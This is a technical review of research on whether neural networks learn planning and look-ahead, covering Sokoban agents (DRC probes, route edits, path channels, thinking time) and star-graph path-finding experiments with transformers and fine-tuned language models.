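*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) addresses this problem by using the same method every time to evaluate the positions where the solver's look-ahead stops. The solver plays on at random from each position and averages the returns. The effective horizon measures how much exhaustive look-ahead the solver needs in addition to this random play.

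Their measure rests on a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy. Suppose there are $A$ possible actions at every step and an episode lasts $T$ steps. The algorithm settles the actions one at a time:

1. It tries every sequence of $k$ actions from the current position.
2. After each sequence it plays at random to the end of the episode, $m$ times over, and averages the returns.
3. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

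The whole procedure takes $T^2 A^k m$ steps of play, which equals $T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}$. If $m_k$ is the smallest number of random games that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

$$H = \min_k\,(k + \log_A m_k)$$

With four actions, for instance, looking one step ahead and playing 64 random games per action gives $H = 1 + \log_4 64 = 4$, because the 64 games take as much computation as three more steps of exhaustive look-ahead.

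Laidlaw and colleagues worked out $H$ for some simple cases. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, a random game that starts with the right action succeeds with probability $1/A^{T-1}$. The algorithm then needs about $A^{T-1}$ games, and $H$ is about as long as the episode. If every correct action earns 1 and every wrong one earns nothing, a few random games are enough to identify the better action, so $H$ is small and barely grows with $T$. Delaying all of that reward until the end of the episode doesn't change $H$, because the average returns stay the same.

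They then calculated $H$ for 155 deterministic environments, mostly shortened video games along with some grid worlds. In 104 of them, a player who always chose the action with the best average result under random play would play optimally. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Predictions based on $H$ had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual training time, compared with 0.24 for predictions based on episode length and number of actions alone. Reinforcement learning can thus succeed on a long task because the results of random play are enough to identify good actions, so success on such a task is poor evidence of learned search.

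The effective horizon is less useful for puzzles that change every time. Each of the 155 environments has a fixed start and no randomness, so an agent only needs to learn one sequence of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that $H$ doesn't capture generalization across situations. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extends the idea to environments with randomness.

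The star graph $G(2,6)$ illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent can walk through the same graph repeatedly, can only move outwards, and earns a reward at the goal. It has no decisions to make after the first step, so one random game per branch reveals the answer and $H = 1$. But the look-ahead depth is still 6 for a network that sees a new graph each time and must answer without trying any moves. The zig-zag levels are probably the reverse case. The player has almost nothing to decide, but random moves would hardly ever get a box through the lanes.

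### Levels that agents failed

Most Sokoban experiments rely on the three difficulty grades of the Boxoban collection instead of these measures. Guez and colleagues created the grades by testing levels on trained agents.

The unfiltered levels, 900,000 for training and 100,000 for testing, come from a random level generator, with repeats removed. To find medium levels, the team trained a DRC(1,1), the smallest version of the network, and reset its internal state at every move so that it couldn't carry a plan forward. This agent solved about 95 percent of the unfiltered levels. The team then generated more levels and kept those that the agent failed to solve in ten attempts. At that success rate, no more than about one level in twenty could pass the filter, so the 500,000 medium levels (450,000 for training and 50,000 for testing) must have come from at least ten million candidates.

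To select the hard levels, the team trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85 percent. They then ran it on a separate batch of medium levels and kept the first 3,332 that it failed ten times.

"Hard" in Boxoban therefore means "hard for a particular DRC(3,3)". Some of these levels may need deep look-ahead, while others may just have layouts that were rare in that agent's training. Because the hard set contains only levels that this agent failed, it is likely to put similar agents at a disadvantage against networks with different weaknesses. The medium set was filtered using a network without memory, so it probably contains an unusual number of levels where memory helps. That makes it suitable for studying whether agents carry plans from move to move, but it could exaggerate how much plans matter in Sokoban generally. The grades also overlap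 in difficulty because the hard levels were not removed from the unfiltered set.

### Choosing what to vary

Whichever measure researchers vary, other things tend to change with it, and they can control some of these.

| Measure | What tends to change with it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Solution length | Delay before the main reward, chance of solving the puzzle by luck, board size | Add forced moves on a board of fixed size and keep the timing of rewards the same |
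| Branching factor | Number of positions, score from guessing | Measure scores relative to guessing |
| Solver effort | How well the solver's estimate happens to suit the puzzle | Compare several solvers |
| Look-ahead depth $L$ | Number of points, length of the input, number of branches that fit | Match graphs for size |
| Effective horizon | Where the rewards are, how the agent explores | Keep rewards and starting policy fixed |
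| Failure rate of an agent | That agent's design and training | Filter with an agent of a different design from those in the study |

Star graphs allow an unusually close match. $G(4,3)$ and $G(2,6)$ both have 13 points and 12 connections, so a transformer receives inputs of the same length, but the look-ahead depth is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Guessing a neighbour of the start succeeds a quarter of the time in $G(4,3)$ and half the time in $G(2,6)$. Xu and colleagues correct for this with a skill score,

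$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, separately on each shape, it scored 0.97 on $G(4,3)$ and −0.02 on $G(2,6)$. The number of branches still differs between the two graphs, but having fewer branches should, if anything, have made $G(2,6)$ easier.

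## Sokoban agents on easy and hard levels

Most of what researchers know about look-ahead in Sokoban networks comes from agents trained on easy levels. Guez et al., Taufeeque et al., Bush et al. and Rusch et al. all used Boxoban's 900,000 unfiltered levels for their main training runs. They mostly used the medium and hard levels for later tests, which can't show whether training on harder levels would have made the agents look further ahead.

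### Changing the training levels

Guez and colleagues ran two experiments that changed the training levels. In the first, they reduced the variety. They trained the DRC(3,3) and the smaller DRC(1,1), which does about a third as much computation, on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 unfiltered levels and tested every agent on the same unseen levels.

With 10,000 training levels, the DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on unseen levels than on its training levels. For the DRC(1,1), the gap was 33.5 points. The DRC(3,3) is the larger network and has more room to memorize, so one might have expected it to have the larger gap. Better exploration may have contributed to its advantage but can't fully explain it, because the DRC(3,3) still did better on new levels when both networks learned by copying an expert's moves and fitted the small training sets about equally well.

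With only 1,000 levels, the agents solved a smaller share even of the levels they trained on. This fits poorly with the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, in which fewer instances leave more training effort for each one. Guez and colleagues suggested that an agent can memorize a solution only after it has found one, and that a varied set contains enough easy levels to help the agent learn to solve harder ones. The toy model doesn't include this dependence on early success. The experiment measured only success rates, which can't distinguish learned search from good general heuristics because either would carry over to new levels.

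In the second experiment, agents trained directly on medium levels. After a billion steps, the DRC(3,3) solved 91.5 percent of unseen medium levels. The DRC(9,1), with nine separate layers, learned more slowly at first but reached 94 percent. It also solved 80 percent of the hard levels in under 48 minutes of computation. An explicit tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94 percent of the hard levels but took ten hours.

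Guez and colleagues plotted these learning curves alongside the curve for a DRC(3,3) trained on unfiltered levels. In a later replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, a DRC(3,3) trained for a billion steps on unfiltered levels solved 70.4 percent of medium levels, about 21 percentage points less than the original agent trained on medium levels. The two teams used different code, but their learning curves were compatible, so most of the gap probably comes from the training levels.

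Training on medium levels therefore makes an agent much better at them. The training may extend the agent's look-ahead, teach it to recognize more kinds of blocked position, or teach it to wait longer before its first push. Success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations, and Guez and colleagues reported their look-ahead test only for agents trained on unfiltered levels.

### Harder tests after easy training

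In a harder test, agents trained on levels with four boxes played levels with up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, the DRC(3,3)'s success rate fell by 3.5 percentage points and the DRC(1,1)'s by 18.5. An older agent with a learned simulator of the game had lost 34 points in the same setup. The result suggests that the DRC(3,3) learned something it can apply to one box after another. It is weaker evidence about depth, because three more boxes add work without necessarily making any decision depend on events further ahead.

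In the other test, Guez and colleagues gave agents extra thinking time by holding them still for up to ten steps at the start of medium levels. The DRC agents then solved about 5 percent more of these levels, a result that held across five networks tested on the same 5,000 levels. An LSTM without the grid-shaped state did not improve. Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7 percent with six thinking steps and a slight decline beyond sixteen.

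They also examined the levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but failed with none. In these levels, the agent without thinking time put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and six thinking steps removed the error. In one example, the agent without thinking time starts by pushing box C one square to the right, then blocks box B from its target while trying to bring box A to its own. This is the same kind of mistake as the greedy push in the corridor level from the introduction. With thinking time, the agent delivers A first, then B, then C.

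Extra thinking time doesn't always help. In another level, the agent solved the puzzle with or without extra thinking steps, but took a longer route with them. It solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. A procedure that kept its best plan so far would not lose a solution by running longer, so the network's computation is less orderly than a textbook search program's.

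### Plans as maps of arrows

On hard levels, the probe for box movements predicts at least 90 percent of the agent's pushes 50 steps before they happen. The median solution of an unfiltered training level takes only 30 steps.

However, many of the 50 steps are walking. For each square, the probe recovers the direction of the next push off that square, but not when that push will happen. A network could represent these directions without working through 50 moves in order. The result is good evidence that the agent settles on routes for its boxes long before it pushes them, but weaker evidence of look-ahead 50 moves deep, as defined above.

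To see how these maps formed, Bush and colleagues drew an arrow on every square where their probe predicted a push, and redrew the arrows after each run through the network's layers. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first marked a direct but impossible route, then a longer detour. In another, the agent swapped the targets it had assigned to two boxes. It also revised its routes when the researchers made walls appear or disappear mid-level, which never happened in training.

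They chose these examples by hand, but they also measured the trend over 1,000 episodes. In each, they gave the agent five thinking steps, enough for fifteen runs through its layers. The arrows matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over these runs. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same improvement in their own agent, and also found that its plans grew longer.

To test whether the agent follows its map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They edited its internal state by adding the probe's signal for "never" to squares on the short route and the signal for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

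| Edited layer | Player takes the long route | Random edit | Box takes the long route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits varied greatly, but the probe's edits were clearly better in every layer. However, these levels are artificial because each offers exactly two routes. In ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' edits redirected a box about half the time.

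Many edits failed because the agent refused to push a box somewhere it could never leave. When the researchers tried three alternative directions for each edit, and counted it as a success if any of them worked without trapping the box, the success rate rose to 82.5 percent. When they forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better one and followed that. The network thus keeps checking the map against the board, which partly meets Bush and colleagues' requirement that planning include evaluation.

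### When thinking time begins to help

Both teams also tracked these abilities during training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well a probe could read its plan and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together, and thinking time helped reliably only once the plans were well formed.

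This correlation alone is modest evidence, because almost any two abilities improve together early in training. But it fits well with the edits, which show that the agent uses the plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked their agent over two billion training steps, comparing its success with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the gain from thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until about 200 million. After that, the gain held steady on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. The researchers speculated that the agent was learning when to take extra time on medium levels, and so benefited less from the thinking steps they added.

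Thinking time can only help on levels the agent would otherwise fail, so the gain on medium levels may have shrunk simply because the agent failed fewer of them. It failed about 52 percent of medium levels after 100 million steps and about 23 percent after two billion. If thinking time had fixed the same fraction of failures throughout, the gain would have shrunk by more than half. The shrinking gain therefore doesn't show that the agent came to rely less on look-ahead or that heuristics replaced planning, as a comparison with the chess transformer might suggest.

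These results come from varying the amount of training while keeping the training levels fixed. They show that easy levels are enough for plans to emerge, and that plans emerge early in training. Boxoban's unfiltered set includes occasional hard levels, which may have contributed, but these runs can't show how much.

### Walking in circles

An agent that does better with extra time can benefit from delaying its next push. In the medium levels, Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 cycles, in which the agent walked around and returned to its starting position without touching a box.

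Most cycles began within the first five steps of a level, before the agent had committed itself. On hard levels, the agent's plan was worse when a cycle began, with an F1 score of about 51 compared with 68 at the same point in episodes without a cycle. The plan then improved by 0.96 points per step during a cycle, faster than the 0.60 outside one.

Two interventions support the idea that the agent circles to gain time. Six forced thinking steps eliminated about three quarters of the early cycles. The team also held the agent still just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more. When they retrained the network with a way to wait that carried a smaller penalty, waiting replaced many of the steps it had spent circling.

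The researchers acknowledge that some cycles are probably accidents. They also found little sign that the network represents that it is circling. A probe for this scored only 31, compared with about 13 for a rule that always answers "yes". The agent may have learned to keep away from boxes while its routes are unsettled, which would produce cycles without a separate decision to stop and think.

Circling makes it harder to compare easy and hard levels. If an agent already gains extra thinking time by circling on hard levels, the measured benefit of forced thinking steps will understate how much it depends on computation there.

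### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. To find out, Taufeeque and colleagues studied the weights of the same DRC(3,3), trained on unfiltered levels, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Each of its three layers produces 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, represent future movement. A typical path channel has high values on squares where a box will move right, and another has high values where a box will move down.

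The network updates the channels with kernels, small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from the values around it. The kernels build a route in four stages, which overlap in practice:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that respond to the picture of the board raise the path channels on a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these fragments, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so a route turns mainly when it can't go on.
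3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The kernels that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the last few squares and lets another route grow.
4. **Choosing.** Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value wins.

Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first both routes appear in the channels with similar strength. As the fragments lengthen, the two directions compete on the box's square. The weights slightly favour down, so the down-first route becomes stronger, and within a couple of moves the other disappears. When the researchers deleted the connections through which the two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

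Two boxes may cross the same square at different times, and a single arrow can't point in two directions, so the network has separate short-term and long-term channels. The short-term channels predict movements up to about ten steps away. The long-term channels hold later movements, and the network transfers a movement to the short-term channels once the earlier box has passed. The map of arrows therefore also roughly records the order of movements, which the probes had missed.

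To test whether the path channels matter, the team erased what they carried over from one step to the next, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5 percent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The team also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which keeps long routes from dying out, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on ten-by-ten boards. Successful predictions like this support a mechanism better than suggestive pictures do. The team found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

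This partial account covers in most detail how the network finds a route for one box. It gives less detail on how the network decides which box to move first, which is often the hard part of Sokoban. The agent also has trouble with this decision. In one simple level that Taufeeque and colleagues described in 2024, it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

### Whether the network compares plans

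In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search by weighing several plans against each other. They saw it revise a plan, but never found two plans in its state at once. They also looked for a number that represents how good each plan is. A probe trained on the whole board predicted the network's overall estimate of its return almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares on the planned route. Probes for single squares did worse and showed no pattern that matched the values of competing plans. The researchers acknowledged that the mismatch between thinking time and A* effort was weak evidence, because the network could be searching with a different heuristic.

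The path channels explain these failures. Two routes coexist for only a few updates, and they are often fragments. The 2024 probes also had no separate value to find, because the strength of each route's own channels determines which route prevails.

On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the channels work somewhat like a value function, with targets supplying positive values and obstacles negative ones. They call the agent a mesa-optimizer and say their work establishes that such agents exist. The network fits the search part of the definition well, since it generates alternatives, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. Its objective is harder to identify. Training penalizes every step, yet the channels don't represent a route's length. The agent prefers short routes because their fragments meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer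 of two routes.

The network selects the route that connects first without hitting an obstacle. This usually earns a high return, but it is not the same as estimating the return and maximizing it. Whether the network counts as an optimizer can reasonably depend on whether the term requires an explicit objective or just a process that reliably works towards getting boxes onto targets. The disagreement is now mostly about this definition, which is progress from 2024, when it was about what the network does.

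### Computation that follows the level

If an agent searches, it should need more computation for levels that require longer plans. *Looped Actor* tests this with a network that decides for itself how long to compute. Rusch and colleagues stopped their looping transformer block as soon as its choice of move settled down, or after sixteen loops at most. In symbols, it stops at the first loop $\ell$ for which

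$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\ell-1} \,|\, p_\ell) < \tau$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the set of probabilities it gives to the moves after loop $\ell$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two such sets differ, and $\tau$ is a fixed threshold.

Rusch and colleagues then measured difficulty by the number of pushes left in the shortest solution. In episodes the agent solved, its average number of loops rose from about six with one push left to more than ten with nineteen left. In episodes it failed, the number of loops was not clearly related to the number of pushes left. One would expect this pattern if the loops extend a plan and the agent fails when it doesn't form a working plan.

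A position with many pushes left usually has more boxes off their targets too, so the agent may be solving more separate, shallow problems instead of looking further ahead. The evidence points to both effects. It comes from probes that the researchers trained to predict the pushes of a shortest solution from the network's state, choosing among sixteen combinations of box and direction.

| Push to predict | From the board, before any loop | After one loop | After sixteen loops |
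|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Sixteenth | 16% | – | 30% |

Probe accuracy for the sixteenth push was 27 percent after the first loop and only 30 percent after fifteen more. For the fourth push, it rose from 30 to 45 percent. Random guessing gets about 6 percent. For the next push, accuracy was 50 percent after one loop, not far above the 42 percent from guessing among the pushes that don't hit anything. The extra loops therefore mostly improve the plan for the next few pushes, while the distant part stays rough. The evidence that the agent uses what these probes read is weaker than for the DRC, because the probes came without edits to the network's state.

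The looped network restarts its computation at every move, but a network with memory can spread its computation over several moves. Anokhin and colleagues observed this when they compared two recurrent agents, one with two layers and one with four, that used about the same amount of computation per move. The four-layer agent had the more complete plan at the start of a level, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few moves, and the two then performed almost identically.

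The small DRC(1,1) of Taufeeque and colleagues also forms plans, moves in circles, and gains from thinking time. But the levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions only for the DRC(3,3). More time let the small network fix some mistakes but did not help it solve longer levels. Its fewer weights or its smaller amount of computation per move could be the limit. Bush and colleagues saw something similar with a DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer nine times. It solved 84.9 percent of unseen unfiltered levels, and thinking time added only 0.8 percent on medium ones. For a DRC(9,1) with the same amount of training, the figures were 94.2 and 5.3 percent.

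A network can form a plan without memory. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a residual network, which keeps nothing from one move to the next, and used a probe to predict its future box movements from its internal state. The probe's F1 score was 84.5, close to the 86.4 they got for the DRC(3,3). The residual network builds its plan in its early and middle layers and has to rebuild it at every move. Yet it solved only 59.4 percent of medium levels, while the DRC(3,3) solved 76.6 percent. A probe's score measures how well a network's state predicts its own behaviour, so a high score doesn't show that the plan is good.

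### A game with nearer goals

In an appendix, Bush and colleagues applied their method to a DRC(3,3) trained on Mini PacMan. The player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and special pills let it eat the ghosts for a while. It gets a reward almost every time it eats something, and there is no final arrangement to work towards.

The probe that had worked in Sokoban, which predicts the direction from which the player will next enter each square, found little in this game. A probe limited to the next sixteen steps worked better, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the network represents directions or only the squares the player will visit. The decoded squares formed connected paths that often ended at a pill or an edible ghost. The agent also rewrote large parts of its plan more often than in Sokoban, and seemed to consider several plans at once.

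Several differences between this game and Sokoban could explain why the agent planned less far ahead. The game may require less planning. Its ghosts move, so a long plan goes out of date, and its mazes, rewards and number of possible paths are also different. The results, which Bush and colleagues call very preliminary, suggest that the task shapes the kind of plan a network learns, but they don't identify which feature of the task is responsible.

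### The missing comparison

None of these studies trained matched agents separately on easy and hard levels and compared how far ahead they look. The table separates changes made in training from changes made only at test time.

| Study | Training levels | Changed in training | Changed at test | Measures of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues | Unfiltered, and medium in one experiment | Number and difficulty of levels, network design | Difficulty, number of boxes | Thinking steps, for agents trained on unfiltered levels |
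| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | Unfiltered | Amount of training, network design, cost of waiting | Difficulty, board size | Probes, edits, thinking steps, reading the weights |
| Bush and colleagues | Unfiltered | Amount of training, network design | Difficulty, hand-built levels | Probes, edits, thinking steps |
| Rusch and colleagues | Unfiltered | Number of loops, network design | Pushes left to the solution | Probes, number of loops |
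| Anokhin and colleagues | Randomly generated | Memory, number and width of layers | Nothing | Probes |

Guez and colleagues came nearest to testing whether the difficulty of training levels affects whether a network learns to search. They trained one DRC(3,3) on unfiltered levels and another on medium levels, then tested both on medium levels, but they compared only success rates. Bush and colleagues had the tools to compare plans but left the effect of training conditions to future work.

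The experiment looks feasible. One would train several copies of the DRC(3,3) on each grade for the same number of steps, test all of them on both grades, and apply the existing probes, edits and thinking steps. The two training sets should be the same size, because Guez and colleagues showed that the number of levels matters and Boxoban has twice as many unfiltered training levels as medium ones. Probe scores alone would not be enough, because they were also high for the weaker residual network. It would be better to measure how early an agent's plan contains a correct solution, using levels that both groups can solve and that differ in how long after the first irreversible push its consequences appear.

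Even then, the filter used to select the medium levels could favour networks that use memory well, whether or not they plan deeply. A cleaner test would use newly generated levels that differ only in look-ahead depth, but researchers would first have to decide how to measure that depth in Sokoban.

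## Graph path-finding with one look-ahead depth or many

Graphs allow a comparison that nobody has yet made in Sokoban. Researchers can fix the look-ahead depth exactly, generate as many puzzles of that depth as they like, and train a separate network on each depth. Xu and colleagues did this with star graphs, and even large language models never did better than guessing when trained on graphs six steps deep. Saparov and colleagues mixed depths from 1 to 20 in one training set, and a small six-layer transformer learned to solve nearly all of them. The two results are mostly consistent, although they look contradictory.

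### A task with no useful shortcut

For each star graph $G(k,m)$, with $k$ branches of $m$ points, the network reads the connections in random order, with random numbers as labels, then the start and the goal. It has to name the first point on the branch that leads to the goal. Here is an example of $G(2,3)$:

```
connections:  8-5   4-7   1-9   2-8   7-1   4-2
start: 4      goal: 5      answer: 2
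```

The start connects to 7 and 2, and each of these has one further connection, so nothing near the start shows which is correct. Swapping the labels 5 and 9 in the list of connections changes the answer from 2 to 7 but leaves the area around the start the same. A rule that uses only the connections near the start gives the same answer to both puzzles, so it must get at least one wrong. Every star graph deeper than two steps can be changed like this, so such a rule is right at most one time in $k$ on average. Xu and colleagues also kept every test graph out of the training set, so memorized answers don't help. A network that does better than guessing must have connected the goal to the start through the points between them.

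The easiest method is to work backwards from the goal. The goal 5 connects to 8, and 8 connects to 2, which is next to the start. A depth of $m$ therefore takes $m-1$ look-ups. At a depth of two, one look-up is enough, so the experiments begin at three.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* and reported that transformers failed when they had to learn to write out the whole path. Xu and colleagues asked only for the first point on the path.

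### Training at a single depth

Xu and colleagues started every model at depth three and trained a separate copy for each of five branch counts (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10). If at least one copy scored so high that guessing would match it less than once in 100,000 tries, they repeated the process from the original weights at depth four, and so on. The only feedback was the correct first point, so a model that traced half of the branch got no credit.

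Their small transformer had eight layers, 1.6 million weights and no previous training. The other models were language models already trained on large amounts of text, which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on star graphs. The table shows how many of the five branch counts each model learned.

| Model | Training graphs per copy | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
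| Small transformer | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Almost every copy had a skill score close to 1 (perfect) or close to 0 (guessing). Qwen 3-32B has about 20,000 times as many weights as the small transformer but gained only two steps. Versions of the small transformer with up to 32 layers, eight attention heads or four times the width all still failed at depth four, and some did worse than the original at depth three.

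Model size helped much more with breadth than with depth. The small transformer failed on $G(10,3)$, graphs with ten branches of depth three, while every language model solved them. Qwen 2.5-7B could solve these 31-point graphs but did no better than guessing on $G(2,4)$, which has only nine points.

The learning curves suggest why depth and breadth have different effects. In the first of two training stages, the network learned to name any neighbour of the start. This usually took longer with more branches, and the small transformer never managed it with ten. In the second stage, accuracy either jumped to nearly 100 percent or stayed at the level of guessing while the network memorized its training graphs. Depth caused failures only in this second stage, in both small and large models. The sudden jump makes sense because half of a correct trace gets no credit, so training has no gradual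 improvement to follow.

Harder training might produce planning, shortcuts or no learning, and this is clearly a case of no learning. That is partly because of the design, since a network's only useful fallback in a star graph is to guess a neighbour.

The results at depth five are uneven. Qwen 3-32B learned graphs with four or five branches but not those with two, three or ten, while GPT-4o failed only on those with four. Breadth can't explain this pattern, so the cause is probably luck in individual training runs. Saparov and colleagues also found large differences between runs that differed only in their random starting weights. The ceiling may therefore be a depth at which success becomes rare, and an occasional run might get past it if training is repeated many times.

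The single-depth design also has a weakness. GPT-4o already beat guessing at depths three and four before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on just 100 graphs extended this to depth five. Although the fine-tuning used only one depth, it built on abilities the model already had at shallower depths, and only the small transformer started from scratch.

### Prompting a newer model

OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study (March 2026), so Xu and colleagues gave it three solved examples in the prompt instead. With its written reasoning turned off, it beat guessing at look-ahead depths of up to seven.

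This number comes from a different kind of experiment, which measures what the model had already learned from its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect that data, and it may well have included path-finding problems of many depths. The model's performance declined gradually, with an average skill of 0.82 at five steps and 0.63 at six, while the fine-tuned models dropped from near-perfect scores to guessing.

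The exact ceiling also depends on the size of the test. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.19 at six steps, which Xu and colleagues counted as a failure because no single branch count passed their strict threshold. But they used only 100 test graphs per branch count, and with ten branches the model scored 0.17, just short of the 0.178 it needed. All five scores were above zero, and together they are very unlikely to be luck. Nobody seems to have published the same test on the stronger models released since, so seven steps may not be the current limit.

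### How the small transformer finds the answer

To study how the small transformer succeeded, Xu and colleagues measured how much of its attention to the connections went to those on the correct branch. Equal attention to all connections would give a share of $1/k$. The share was about $1/k$ in every failed case and well above it in the successful cases with three or more branches. With four and five branches, the early layers attended to the goal and later layers to points closer and closer to the start, as one would expect if the network traces the branch backwards.

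With two branches, the share stayed near one half even when the network succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network may follow one branch forwards and choose the other if the first doesn't lead to the goal. The attention patterns are only correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the edits to the Sokoban networks, which changed what the agents did.

Tracing a branch backwards is look-ahead, but it isn't search as defined earlier, because the network follows one route and never compares it with another. The network can do this on star graphs because the route back from the goal has no forks. The experiment therefore shows how hard look-ahead is to learn, and a puzzle that also required comparing routes would presumably be at least as hard.

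### Working beyond the training depth

For each language model, Xu and colleagues took the copy trained on the hardest graphs it had mastered and tested it, without further training, at depths from three to ten. For Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o, this copy had trained only on five-step graphs. It solved shallower graphs almost perfectly and also beat guessing on deeper ones, though its scores fell as depth increased. Qwen 3-32B stayed above guessing up to eight steps. (For GPT-4o, one passage gives a limit four steps beyond the training depth, which would be nine, but the paper's summary gives eight as the maximum for any model.)

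Copies of the model trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, so training on five-step graphs was the best way to get a model to solve eight-step ones. This rules out the simplest explanation of the ceiling, that the models cannot do more than five steps in a forward pass, because training on five steps can produce weights that work at greater depths.

On deeper graphs, many of the models' wrong answers were points further along the correct branch. In the example above, this would mean answering 8 instead of 2, as though the trace had started from the goal and stopped too soon. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95 percent of the errors were of this kind. Copies trained on graphs one step too deep to learn didn't make such errors. A test that only marks answers right or wrong would fail both kinds of copy, although one had looked most of the way ahead.

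### Writing the steps out

In a control experiment, the models learned to write the route from the goal back to the first point before answering. The language models then reached near-perfect scores at every depth tested, including twenty steps, and their training loss levelled off after about 20 updates. The small transformer also solved most twenty-step graphs, failing only on those with ten branches.

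This shows that the task is easy once a model has the method. It doesn't show which part of the change mattered, because writing out the steps adds both a training signal and a forward pass for each step.

A further experiment by Xu and colleagues separates the two. They trained the small transformer to write the full route, then removed the written steps one by one from the start of the route until only the answer was left. The final network had to do everything in one forward pass, like the network that had failed at depth four. On graphs with two branches, it scored 0.99 at depth four and 1.00 at depths five and six, but failed at depth seven. With three or more branches, it still couldn't get past depth three. So a network this small can look ahead six steps, at least on graphs with two branches, but it doesn't learn to do so when training scores only the answer at a single depth.

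### Training at many depths

Saparov and colleagues compared training on random, star and balanced graphs of up to 41 points. They trained each copy of their six-layer network on 883 million graphs, which a program generated during training.

The copy trained on random graphs did poorly on deeper puzzles, even at depths that appeared in its training set. For example, its accuracy was low at five steps because five-step puzzles are rare among random graphs and it had seen too few. The copy trained on star graphs saw many combinations of branch count and length, and did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on random ones, whose layouts vary more. The copy trained on balanced graphs saw all depths up to 20 equally often and was nearly perfect on everything.

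The comparison between random and balanced graphs supports the idea that deeper training puzzles lead to deeper look-ahead. Both training sets had the same number of examples, but only the balanced set contained enough deep puzzles. However, the balanced graphs also remove simple heuristics, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from depth alone.

The copy trained only on balanced graphs of up to 12 steps could not get past 14 steps, although its input had room for 20. It had learned something that worked slightly beyond its training depths, but not a procedure it could continue for as many steps as necessary.

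Saparov and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the numbered connections with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", so the findings don't depend on how they wrote the graphs.

### Path merging

The balanced copy solves these puzzles by merging sets of reachable points, with one set for each point in the graph. Suppose the start is 1, the goal is 9, the correct path runs from 1 through 2, 3 and so on to 9, and a wrong branch begins at 10. In the ideal case, the sets grow like this:

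1. Each point's set covers one step. The set for 1 contains 2 (and 10), the set for 2 contains 3, and so on.
2. In the next layer, 1 copies the set stored at 2, so its own set now reaches 3. In the same layer, the set for 3 grows to reach 5.
3. Now 1 copies the set stored at 3 and reaches 5, while the set for 5 grows to reach 9.
4. Finally, 1 copies the set stored at 5 and reaches 9, the goal.

Three doublings are enough to get from one step to eight, and the network does them for all points in parallel. The set for 2 ends up containing the goal and the set for 10 doesn't, so 2 is the correct first move. The method also works in reverse, with each point's set containing the points that lead to it.

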